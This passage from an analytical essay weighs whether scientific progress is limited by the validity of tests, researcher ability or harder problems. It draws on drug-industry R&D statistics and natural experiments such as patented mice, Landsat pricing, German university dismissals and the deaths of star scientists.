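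BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 26 novel approvals in the first half of 2026, up from 19 a year earlier. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counted another 22 in the third quarter. The combined total of 48 in nine months may not be a record pace, because trade outlets don't always count the same products as the FDA. The agency's own total for 2025 rises from 46 to 58 if it includes approvals by its centre for products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

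Other figures are less encouraging. Half of the novel drugs in 2025 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that as approvals rose, the number of eligible patients per drug fell. *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, by the consultancy Deloitte, estimates that large companies' average cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, though Deloitte changed which companies it followed. In Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, the expected annual return on late-stage drugs reached 7.0 per cent in 2025, but only 2.9 per cent without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs.

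Drug development hasn't become faster either. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, while success rates held steady. The industry now produces more drugs than it did before 2010, but each one costs more.

### How good disease models put themselves out of work

Scannell and his co-authors think the average validity of the tests in use fell over the decades, because the best tests led to good drugs and were then no longer needed. Laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, predicted very well which drugs would work in people. They led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. Once the patents expired and the drugs became cheap, companies had little reason to look for more, so they had little use for the models. Companies kept using models that rarely led to a cure,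 because patients still needed one.

Many such tests have survived in cancer research. For decades, researchers tested cell-killing drugs on fast-growing cancer cells, in a dish or in mice. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Doctors had known since the 1960s that growth rate affects how well these drugs work. The tests found drugs that cure childhood leukaemia and a few other rare cancers but do little for most patients with advanced disease. The tests were valid for a small group of cancers, but researchers used them for nearly all cancers.

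Companies sometimes replaced good tests with faster ones. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds against bacterial infections in live animals. By the late 1990s, companies were testing around ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins, yet Scannell and colleagues judge the older method more productive. A test on an isolated protein can't show whether a drug will get into a living bacterium. But the later chemists may also have had a harder task, because earlier researchers had already found the easier antibiotics.

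This account explains how early tests could become far cheaper without making drugs cheaper. Its main weakness is that nobody has measured the average validity of disease models in 1950 or 2010, so the evidence comes from individual cases and the mathematics of screening.

### Tougher regulation and better existing drugs

Regulators demand more evidence than they did in 1950, which makes trials slower and more expensive. Scannell and Singh describe how researchers between the 1950s and 1970s could move quickly from the laboratory to patients, and discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. Human subjects are a nearly perfect model of patients, so stricter rules also made early testing less valid by forcing researchers to rely on animals for longer. Many of those rules protect patients from experiments that doctors would now find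 appalling.

Regulation could explain much of the rise in costs, but it is a weaker explanation for why results differ so much between diseases under the same regulators. In data from Shih and colleagues on about 10,000 drugs, discussed by Scannell and colleagues, one class of stomach-acid drugs always succeeded against duodenal ulcers, while a class of drugs meant to protect the brain after a stroke always failed. Copying may explain part of this contrast, since a company developing the fifth drug of a proven type already knows that the approach works.

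Existing drugs also make it harder for new ones to succeed. A new blood-pressure pill has to compete with several good ones that cost very little. Unbranded copies made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90 per cent by the time Scannell wrote his essay. He thinks this growing stock of cheap drugs is arguably the most important cause of the decline, because it pushes companies towards diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. Those diseases often have the worst laboratory models, so in his account companies face both harder problems and poorer tests.

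Poor tests and diseases that are hard to treat seem more plausible explanations than a decline in researchers' ability. That decline would have to have been much worse among people studying Alzheimer's disease than among those studying ulcers. The screening model can't rule it out, though, because when good candidates are rare, a modest fall in the quality of ideas causes a large fall in successes.

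The recovery since 2010 doesn't settle the matter. Scannell attributes part of it to genetic methods that match drugs to the right patients. But 72 per cent of the novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 went through at least one programme to speed up development or review, so more flexible regulation may also have helped.

### Genetic evidence as a better test

Drug developers can use genetic evidence to check an idea in people before they have a drug. People who inherit a faulty copy of a gene called PCSK9 have unusually low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Comparing them with other people is in effect a long trial of switching the gene off, and drugs that block the gene's protein do lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks.

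Earlier research suggested that drug projects with human genetic support were about twice as likely to succeed as those without it. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with a decade's worth of new genetic data and found that supported projects were 2.6 times as likely to succeed. If 8 per cent of unsupported projects succeeded, about 21 per cent of supported ones would. Most supported projects would still fail, but each success would require about five candidates instead of twelve.

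Companies chose which projects to pursue, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Projects with genetic support may also have had better teams or targeted diseases that are easier to treat. But Minikel and colleagues found a larger advantage when they could be more confident which gene was responsible, as you'd expect if the genetic evidence itself was informative. Scannell and colleagues also report that evidence from single-gene disorders predicts success much better than the weak statistical associations typical of common diseases.

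A test can be both fast and valid when researchers understand the cause of a disease well enough. Cystic fibrosis is an especially good example. It is caused by a fault in a single gene, which affects a channel that carries chloride through cell membranes. The company Vertex looked for drugs that repaired this channel in patients' own cells. Because the channel also controls salt in sweat, doctors could measure a drug's effect within days, and this predicted long-term improvement in the lungs. Vertex's choice of a disease where this was possible was also partly a matter of judgement.

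### When experience makes people better judges

Poor feedback also affects researchers' ability. Gary Klein had studied firefighters who seemed to sense danger correctly, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that an experienced person's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the person has had enough practice, with prompt, clear feedback, to learn them.

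Firefighting and chess largely meet these conditions, but picking shares and forecasting distant political events don't. When the conditions aren't met, people can gain confidence over the years without becoming more accurate. Kahneman had seen this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he and his colleagues watched candidates for officer training work together on an obstacle course. The psychologists felt sure they could tell who would lead well. Reports from the training school showed that their predictions were barely better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next group.

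Drug developers get worse feedback than firefighters. Scannell and colleagues note that companies drop many projects for reasons unrelated to the tests, that it can take decades to learn whether a test was any good, and that there is often little incentive to investigate failures. Suppose an ordinary manager picks drugs that succeed 10 per cent of the time and an excellent one picks drugs that succeed 20 per cent of the time. If each completes ten projects, the excellent manager has an 11 per cent chance of no successes and the ordinary one has a 65 per cent chance of at least one, so their colleagues could easily promote the wrong person.

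Researchers in a field with poor tests may have poor judgement because they never had a chance to improve it. Replacing them with cleverer people would help less than it seems, since they would learn from the same feedback. Better tests could gradually improve both the field's results and its researchers' judgement.

### Slow tests can be good, and fast checking isn't enough

A slow test may still be the best one available. Some outcomes, such as whether a treatment prevents dementia, take years to happen, and a trial that waits for them may be much more useful than a quick measurement that doesn't predict them. A funder who sees that a field's tests take years can conclude that the field learns slowly, but not that anyone knows how to speed it up without losing validity.

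Faster tests would also help little if researchers had no promising ideas to test. A funder would need to know whether researchers have plausible ideas waiting, and whether getting results sooner would change which ones they pursue.

In mathematics, quick checking can do little to help researchers find ideas. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed the American Mathematical Society that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone in the audience could have checked the multiplication by hand within an hour, but Cole reportedly said that finding the two numbers had taken him "three years of Sundays".

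## Does a field speed up when it gets a new instrument or dataset?

If validation limits a field, results should improve soon after researchers get better or cheaper tests, and people who previously lacked access should account for much of the gain. If researcher ability is the limit, output should barely change, or only the leading groups should benefit.

A simple before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because most fields grow anyway. Economists look for a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes access to one research tool but not to similar ones. They can then calculate:

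effect = (output after / output before, with the change) / (output after / output before, without it)

Suppose papers using a newly available kind of mouse rise from 100 to 117 a year, while papers using mice that were always available fall from 100 to 90. The effect is 1.17/0.90 = 1.30, or a 30 per cent increase, although the raw increase is only 17 per cent.

A rise in the number of papers after a field gets a new instrument or dataset is, on its own, weak evidence that validation was limiting the field. People usually do more of anything that becomes easier, and researchers with mediocre ideas can write papers too, so a field limited by ability might also publish more. A rise in good papers by newcomers would be harder to explain if able researchers were scarce.

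### Patented mice

Biologists engineer mice to study human diseases. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two of the methods. One produces "Oncomice", which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. Laboratories that wanted a licence had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit informal sharing and promise the company part of the revenue from any commercial product. Developing a new line of mice from scratch took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

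The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, reached agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999. The Cre-lox agreement, available from NIH, let government scientists use the method for free in non-commercial research. University researchers could get the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, with a simple licence.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used these agreements as a natural experiment. Researchers who use an engineered mouse usually cite the article that first described it. The study compared citations to 130 of these articles on Cre-lox mice and Oncomice with citations to 2,041 on other mice. Most of the comparison articles described "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah had a patent on the method for making them but never enforced it.

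Annual citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the comparison group. The increase was 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice but 27 per cent for Oncomice, which the Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying in defiance of DuPont. Citations in 50 leading journals rose by 41 per cent, so the increase wasn't confined to minor journals.

The gains came mainly from people who hadn't used the mice before. The table combines estimates by Murray and colleagues with others from Aghion's 2016 lecture slides, *Économie de la science*. "New" means that the author, institution, keyword or journal had not previously appeared in citations to that mouse.

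| What the economists counted | Change for new ones | Change for old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not statistically significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (not statistically significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

Research on a given engineered mouse normally becomes more repetitive over the years. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) reports that new keywords kept declining in research on knock-out mice but became more common in research on newly accessible mice. Cheaper access also doesn't seem to have discouraged inventors, since the published version of Murray and colleagues' paper (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice.

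The effect grew over time. Aghion's slides show an immediate increase of about 15 per cent, followed by roughly 5 per cent more each year, in estimates that allow for the possibility that the two groups were already on different trends. New groups need time to obtain mice, breed them and publish, so an analyst who looked only at the first year or two would have underestimated the benefit.

The 30 per cent figure may still overstate the gain to biology. Murray and colleagues think that scientists put off by the licences had been doing other projects, some of which they presumably dropped once they could get the mice. The newly accessible mice were also a small part of the field. Given the paper's average citation rates, a 30 per cent increase is about 500 extra citations a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of citations to all the mice in the sample. This estimate excludes mice created after 1998, so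 the full effect was probably larger. Still, restrictions on a tool can severely limit the people who need it without slowing the whole field much.

### Satellite images

Landsat, a series of American satellites, has photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and prohibited sharing. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. A typical study needed at least six images to observe change in three places, so the minimum cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had them.

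Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 Landsat publications to the places they studied. Each image covers a fixed block of land about 115 miles across. Clouds and technical faults left some blocks with few good images by 1985, while others had many. Cheaper access should have helped most in blocks with more images, so the researchers compared blocks with above-average and below-average coverage before and after 1995.

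They estimate that better access tripled the number of publications per block and increased the number of highly cited ones sixfold. These figures compare well-covered blocks with poorly covered ones, so they don't mean that Landsat research tripled worldwide. Highly cited papers were so rare, about one a year for every 500 blocks, that a few more could change the sixfold estimate a lot. But the direction is the same in a separate comparison with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science, where Landsat papers also increased disproportionately.

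Universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world gained more than the top 50, and poorer countries gained more than rich ones. Papers by teams new to Landsat were 15 per cent more likely than those by existing users to study a place that no Landsat paper had covered before. Outside the United States, the new teams worked on average 3,196 km from these places, whereas Nagaraj and colleagues calculated that existing users would have been 5,799 km away. The new teams also studied new subjects, such as a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan, China.

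The evidence about new places and subjects is weaker than the evidence about the number of papers. Every field gains newcomers over a decade as students graduate, and the researchers call those results descriptive rather than causal. They also mention earlier work in which access to research materials wasn't enough for scientists who lacked the experience or resources to use them.

The response is surprisingly large, given that halving the cost of a test improved results by only about a tenth in the previous section's screening model. But that model describes a team that can already afford a hundred tests per round. A price cut matters much more when it lets a researcher afford their first Landsat study. A high price can therefore hold back a field's outsiders while barely affecting its leaders.

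Landsat images became completely free in 2008. *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications* reports an exponential increase in their use afterwards, with 27,392 Landsat papers by July 2020. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to separate the effect of free images from the effects of faster computers and growing interest in the climate.

### A games accessory in the laboratory

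In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a camera that let people control Xbox games by moving their bodies. Microsoft soon sold eight million of them, according to Scientific American. Hackers worked out how to use the Kinect without the console, which gave researchers a cheap motion sensor.

*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) studied how the Kinect changed research teams. Teams needed motion-sensing specialists less, and specialists from other areas could take part more easily. Before the Kinect, these teams might reasonably have seemed short of motion-sensing experts. Part of that shortage went away when a better instrument did some of the experts' work.

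This complicates the diagnosis, because a shortage of skilled people can depend on how hard the tools are to use. But the result is about who joined the teams, and it doesn't show that their discoveries were better.

### Sharper pictures of proteins

The mouse and satellite changes gave more people access to existing tools, whereas in cryo-electron microscopy the instrument itself improved. Biologists freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice, take pictures of them with an electron microscope and combine the pictures into a three-dimensional structure. From about 2013, new detectors that registered electrons directly made the pictures much sharper.

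Researchers solved a few hundred structures a year this way in the mid-2010s and thousands a year in the 2020s. They could also see details that were blurred in earlier images, and study many proteins that don't form the crystals needed for the older X-ray method. A structure is a better unit of output than a paper because other biologists can check how well it fits the data.

But there is no comparison group. Software improved at about the same time, and institutions bought many more microscopes, so the detectors can't account for all of the speedup. The machines also cost millions of dollars. If rich laboratories gained most at first, the reason could have been their money rather than the ability of their researchers, so who benefited is weak evidence about whether ability was scarce.

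More structures don't necessarily lead to more medicines. Jones mentions cryo-electron microscopy as one of many techniques researchers might use to design a cancer drug. They also have to identify the mutation that drives the cancer, find a compound that blocks its effects without doing too much harm, and test that compound in cells, animals and people.

### When one task becomes millions of times faster

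Jones suggests checking for bottlenecks by asking whether a field's progress explodes when one important task becomes much easier. His example is regression analysis, the standard method in economics for estimating how one quantity varies with others. He estimates that one of the calculations for a large dataset would take him his whole life by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. That is at least a millionfold speedup, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much.

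He sees the same pattern with telescopes and microscopes, which are almost infinitely better than the naked eye. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step in drug design far more productive, but he doesn't think this alone speeds up drug design very much. In her discussion of his paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the others. New tools may create more work for people, who have to decide what to measure and then interpret the results.

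These examples are consistent with the findings on mice and satellites. By Amdahl's law, if calculation took up half of an economist's working time in 1950, making it nearly instant would have almost doubled her output, but any further speedup would have added almost nothing. Calculation may well have been the binding constraint in 1950, even if it isn't now. The natural experiments measure the benefit of relaxing a constraint somewhat, whereas Jones asks what happens after it has almost disappeared.

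His test also doesn't identify the new constraint. Economists can run a million regressions in an afternoon, but they can't rerun a recession with a different interest rate to see whether unemployment would have been lower. So validation is still scarce, even though one part of it has become easy. Others might argue that economists lack good theories, in which case ability would matter more. Either explanation fits equally well with the fact that progress hasn't exploded.

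Jones also bases the comparison on his own impression of economics, not on a measure of progress, and nobody knows how the field would have developed without computers. Computers could have helped a great deal without speeding up progress if the field's remaining questions had become much harder in the meantime.

### What could mislead an analyst

People tend to build instruments for fields that are already promising, so a jump in output after a new instrument arrives might reflect growing interest that would have produced more papers anyway. This is a serious problem when using cryo-electron microscopy as evidence, because biologists wanted better detectors and worked hard to get them. It is less of a problem with the Kinect, which Microsoft developed for video games.

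The mouse agreements fall in between, because academics had lobbied for them for years, but Murray and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could have predicted when they would come. Before the agreements, citations to the restricted mice had followed much the same path as citations to knock-out mice. Landsat users had more warning, because Congress passed the relevant law in 1992, three years before the price fell. Some may have postponed their projects, which would exaggerate the jump. But Nagaraj and colleagues found that further changes in 1999 and 2001 also mattered, so postponement in the early 1990s is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

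A more basic difficulty is that paper and citation counts don't directly measure discoveries. When more people enter a field, they write more papers that cite one another, so citations can rise even if the field hasn't learnt anything important. Ideally, an analyst would count results that people outside the field could use, such as correct forecasts or effective treatments, but these take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a particular mouse or image.

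Data can help researchers come up with ideas as well as check them. A geographer browsing cheap satellite images might notice a shrinking lake that she had never thought to study. Her paper would count as a gain from better access, but it would be wrong to conclude that she had been waiting to test an idea.

A new instrument may change little because it speeds up a measurement that wasn't holding the field back, so a small effect doesn't show that the field lacks able researchers. Cheaper DNA sequencing didn't make drugs cheaper, probably because sequencing was never the test that decided whether a drug worked. The same could happen with new tools for auditing AI models. A better way to tell whether a field is limited by validation or by researcher ability is to check whether candidates are waiting for a later test or the new instrument is going unused.

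## What happens when the best researchers leave or many more arrive?

When a laboratory loses its best researcher, it still has all its equipment. If researcher ability limits the field, the loss should slow the work for years, because few others could do it as well. If validation is the limit, the field should carry on much as before, because someone else will soon use the free instrument time.

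Most of the evidence is about *star researchers*, scientists in the top few per cent of a field by output or citations. Economists can trace their careers in detail, and some stars left or died for reasons unrelated to how their field was doing. The results depend on whose output economists measure, because a star's departure can hurt her co-authors or department without harming the field.

### Dismissals and bombs in German universities

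In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. About a decade later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities.

Neither the Nazi dismissals nor the Allied bombing singled out departments that were already failing. The dismissal law applied to anyone with a Jewish grandparent, and its effects varied widely between departments. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians but no physicists. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination.

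In the 2012 draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger measured the effects by following 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at 35 German and Austrian universities, at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. For each department's output, he counted the papers its members had published in leading journals over about five years. Publishing habits differ between subjects, so he converted this number into standard deviations from the subject's average. His data on bomb damage came from reports that universities had written to obtain money and materials for rebuilding.

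| | Dismissals | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect of a 10% loss | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
| Duration | Output still lower in 1980 | Output recovered by 1961 |
| Estimated papers lost by affected departments | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

An average department had about ten scientists, so a 10 per cent loss meant losing one person. If output followed a normal distribution, that loss would move a typical department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Losing someone in the top 5 per cent of scientists lowered output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, which would move the department to between the 24th percentile and the 5th.

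The dismissed scientists wrote 1,181 papers in leading journals, far fewer than the 9,576 their old departments lost. Waldinger found that the reduction in department size explained only part of the decline. The quality of new recruits also fell, especially where a department had lost outstanding people, because good scientists want to work with other good scientists.

These results show that losing good people harms a department more than losing buildings, but they don't show that researchers' ability limited progress in physics or chemistry. Most of the dismissed scientists found posts abroad, many in the United States and Britain. Other countries therefore gained some of what Germany lost, and physics worldwide may have lost much less than Göttingen did.

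Comparing the loss of 10 per cent of the people with the loss of 10 per cent of the buildings is also uneven, because the people were well above average. The dismissed physicists made up 15 per cent of the profession but had received 64 per cent of the citations to its papers from before 1933. The buildings were presumably more ordinary. Most universities had also rebuilt them by the end of the 1950s, but could not replace a scientist like Einstein in the same way. The lasting effect of the dismissals therefore shows that able people were hard to replace, but not that a field would gain most from having more of them.

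The short-run comparison is less certain than the long-run one. If the two effects had really been equal in 1950, a gap as large as the one observed would still have arisen by chance about one time in ten. The departments that were later bombed had been catching up with the others during the 1930s. Without the war they might have kept catching up, in which case the estimates understate the damage from bombing.

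The more important limitation is how much science has changed. In *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact*, a summary of his findings, Waldinger (2012) cautions that research now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators.

### Losing equipment that nobody sells

In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a collection of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) identified about a hundred such accidents, crimes and natural disasters in Europe and North America, excluding any that killed or injured people. They compared 244 laboratory heads who lost equipment or materials with 244 similar scientists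 elsewhere.

The affected scientists published 16 per cent fewer papers on average and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. The number of papers in the top 5 per cent by quality fell about twice as much as the number in the bottom half. The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, engineered animals and collections of specimens. For those who lost only equipment they could buy again, output dipped for two years at most.

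Baruffaldi and Gaessler think this is consistent with the German results because bombs mostly destroyed things a university could replace. A department can also recover by hiring new people, which an individual who loses 14 years' work cannot do. Their study shows that some research tools are nearly as hard to replace as a scientist, but it doesn't include losses of people, so it can't show whether losing tools or losing people is worse today.

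The two limits are also harder to separate because tools for validation can depend on researchers' ability. A strain of mice that lets a biologist test an idea exists because someone had the skill and patience to breed it. Losing such tools sometimes freed scientists to move on. Those in older laboratories were more likely to recover from the loss, often by changing direction, apparently because their old materials had kept them on a subject with few discoveries left.

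### When a star dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 elite American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. Each had co-authored papers with about 47 other medical-school scientists. The study compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborator had lived.

After the star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. Those whose research topics were closest to the star's lost most. Recent and close collaborators didn't lose significantly more than others, though they would be expected to if the star had supplied a skill their team needed. Neither did co-authors whose star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health, though they would be expected to if the star had helped them get grants. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the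 co-authors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

This is good evidence that exceptional people make others more productive, but a field includes more than one scientist's collaborators. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole subfields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Its algorithm grouped medical papers by keywords, titles and abstracts, so a paper could belong to a subfield even if its authors had never worked with or cited the star.

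| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change relative to similar subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| Total | +5.2% (imprecise) |

Within five years, the extra papers by non-collaborators fully made up for the missing ones. These extra papers were also disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Most of the new authors came from other fields and were not the star's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's main questions, but drew on newer research and rarely built on the star's papers.

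Capable people had apparently been staying out of these subfields while the stars were alive. If ability had been the limit, nobody should have been able to fill the gap a leading scientist left. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. They suspect that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in her own subfield. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators could control access to funding or journals. This looks more like a failure of institutions than a shortage of ability or tests.

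The increase is smaller than it sounds, though, because subfields in both groups were typically shrinking by then, and those that had lost a star shrank more slowly. It also excludes the star's own papers, which are the most direct loss. The newcomers presumably gave up other work, so their old fields may have suffered. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or to particle physics, where they are huge.

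### Mathematics Olympiads

Studies of star researchers choose people for their success, which makes it hard to separate ability from luck or good equipment. It is better to measure ability before people start doing research. One such measure is a score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which high-school students from around the world try to solve six difficult problems worth seven points each.

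Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 and compared those from the same country and period. Each extra point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. If the pattern holds across a full standard deviation of 11 points, a student who scored that much higher published about a third more and received about 60 per cent more citations. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

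Gold medallists were also fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. This ratio is less reliable than the others because only about nine participants, or roughly 0.2 per cent, won one.

The scores measure problem-solving at about age 18, which depends on practice as well as natural talent. They still predict differences among people who were all exceptional, so ability still matters at the very top. But opportunity matters too. Participants from low-income countries published 34 per cent less than those from rich countries with the same score, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that publications by Olympiad participants would rise by about 10 per cent if this gap and a smaller one for middle-income countries disappeared. In the terms Santos and Hani use for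 national economies, talent in mathematics is misallocated, whether or not it is also scarce.

Mathematics is also where ability should matter most, because a mathematician can test an idea without a laboratory. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) examined 2,124 winners of major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. Former contestants in the mathematics Olympiad won 12.6 per cent of the mathematics prizes. Only one prizewinner in any field had competed in the chemistry Olympiad, and none had competed in the biology Olympiad. This fits the idea that talent counts for less where experiments are slow and expensive. But the biology Olympiad began only in 1990, so its former contestants are still young, and its questions may resemble biological research less than Olympiad mathematics problems resemble mathematical research.

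### When many able mathematicians arrive at once

Able researchers can produce more than their colleagues without speeding up the field. They may simply win telescope time, or some other scarce means of testing ideas, that someone else would have used.

The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly increased the supply of talent in American mathematics, as many excellent Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1992. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers then published much less than expected from their earlier careers, and some stopped publishing. The Soviet mathematicians' papers filled the gap, but there was little sign that total output had grown much.

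This displacement would be surprising if ability limited American mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule point out that a limited number of university posts and graduate places can cause it. A talented newcomer who takes a post adds only the difference between her work and that of the person who would otherwise have had it. Counting papers may miss some of the benefit, since journals have limited pages and one deep theorem can be worth more than ten routine ones. Still, the episode suggests that a field can fail to use extra ability even when its ideas take relatively few resources to test.

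### Why a few people produce most of the results

A small minority of scientists write most of the highly cited papers. Amodei treats a similar pattern in biology as a sign that more talent would speed up discovery, but the pattern could have several other causes.

Small differences in skill can lead to large differences in output if research consists of several steps whose effects multiply. Someone 30 per cent better than a colleague at each of six steps would produce almost five times as much. Ability would then explain the difference in output, but the two people would differ less in skill than their publication lists suggest.

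Early success can also make later success more likely, which sociologists call *accumulated advantage*. Suppose two equally able researchers have each won one grant, and each one's chance of winning any later grant is proportional to the number they have already won. After many grants, there is a 50% chance that one of them has won more than three-quarters of the total. An outsider would probably conclude that this person was a much better scientist.

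Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first she wrote, the last or any in between. They could reproduce this pattern with a simple model:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, drawn afresh for each paper, and Q is a number for each scientist that stays roughly constant throughout her career. A scientist with a high Q tends to do better with any project, but one with a modest Q may still have a single famous paper.

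So careers don't depend on luck alone, and someone who writes many successful papers probably has a high Q. But the model estimates Q from citations, which may also reflect a well-funded laboratory or a famous name. Scientists who keep the same advantages throughout their careers would have a stable Q even if they were no more able than anyone else. The Olympiad scores avoid this problem because examiners award them before contestants have any of these advantages.

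### More researchers, less progress from each

Headcount has grown enormously in most fields, which gives another way to look for limits. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

rate of progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that progress per researcher had fallen in almost every area it covers. The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

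The title suggests that problems have become harder, and many economists read the results that way, but each of the limits could produce the same figures for chips. Perhaps each doubling was 18 times as difficult by the end. Perhaps a few hundred exceptional engineers made nearly all the progress throughout, and the people hired since then added little. Or perhaps manufacturers had to build and test each generation of chips before they could design the next, so extra engineers couldn't speed up the cycle. Steady progress with a growing workforce shows only that the extra people weren't enough to speed it up.

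Average ability may fall as a field expands. If a field recruits strictly by ability and grows from the top 1 per cent of the population to the top 10 per cent, its members' average ability falls from 2.67 standard deviations above the population's average to 1.75. Ekerdt and Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this kind of selection accounts for part of the fall in output per researcher.

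The size of that part is hard to estimate because nobody gave the researchers of 1960 and 2010 the same test, so their ability has to be inferred from something else. Fields also don't recruit strictly by ability. The Olympiad results suggest that many people who could do excellent research never get the chance, so a growing field could find some of its best people late. Bloom and colleagues also count researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. A fall in average ability shouldn't affect their result much if employers pay weaker researchers proportionately less, because each of them then counts as only a fraction of a researcher. It could affect the result a lot if pay depends mostly on seniority.

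A lower average wouldn't slow the field down by itself. The original 1 per cent could still do the same work as before, unless they now spent their time supervising and reviewing everyone else.

### Crowded fields

Growth might even make it harder for good ideas to succeed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper had a smaller chance of ever joining it.

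They suggest that readers can't keep up. A scientist in a small field can read most of what her colleagues publish and notice an unusual idea, but in a field with 100,000 papers a year she has to rely on the well-known ones. New ideas then have to compete for attention before anyone tests them. If this is right, researchers lack the time to assess ideas, and better instruments or cleverer authors wouldn't help much. Changing how a field reviews, summarises and rewards work might help more.

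But a field's list of famous papers can stay stable without the field stagnating. A mature field may have found the right foundations, which people should keep citing. Large subjects also tend to be older and could have fewer important discoveries left to make. Chu and Evans measured how attention moves within a subject, not how quickly the subject produces useful results.

### What each pattern can distinguish

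The table shows what an analyst should expect to see across a whole field under each explanation, assuming the field's tests stay the same.

| Pattern | If validation binds | If researcher ability binds | If problems are getting harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading researcher leaves | Little change, as others use the freed tests | A lasting fall | Little change beyond the existing decline |
| Many exceptional people arrive | Longer queues for tests, modest gains | A large and lasting rise | A rise that later fades |
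| Many ordinary researchers arrive | Little change | Little change | A rise, with less from each person |
| Output per researcher falls as the field grows | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| A few people produce most results | Expected, if they have the best access to tests | Expected | Expected |
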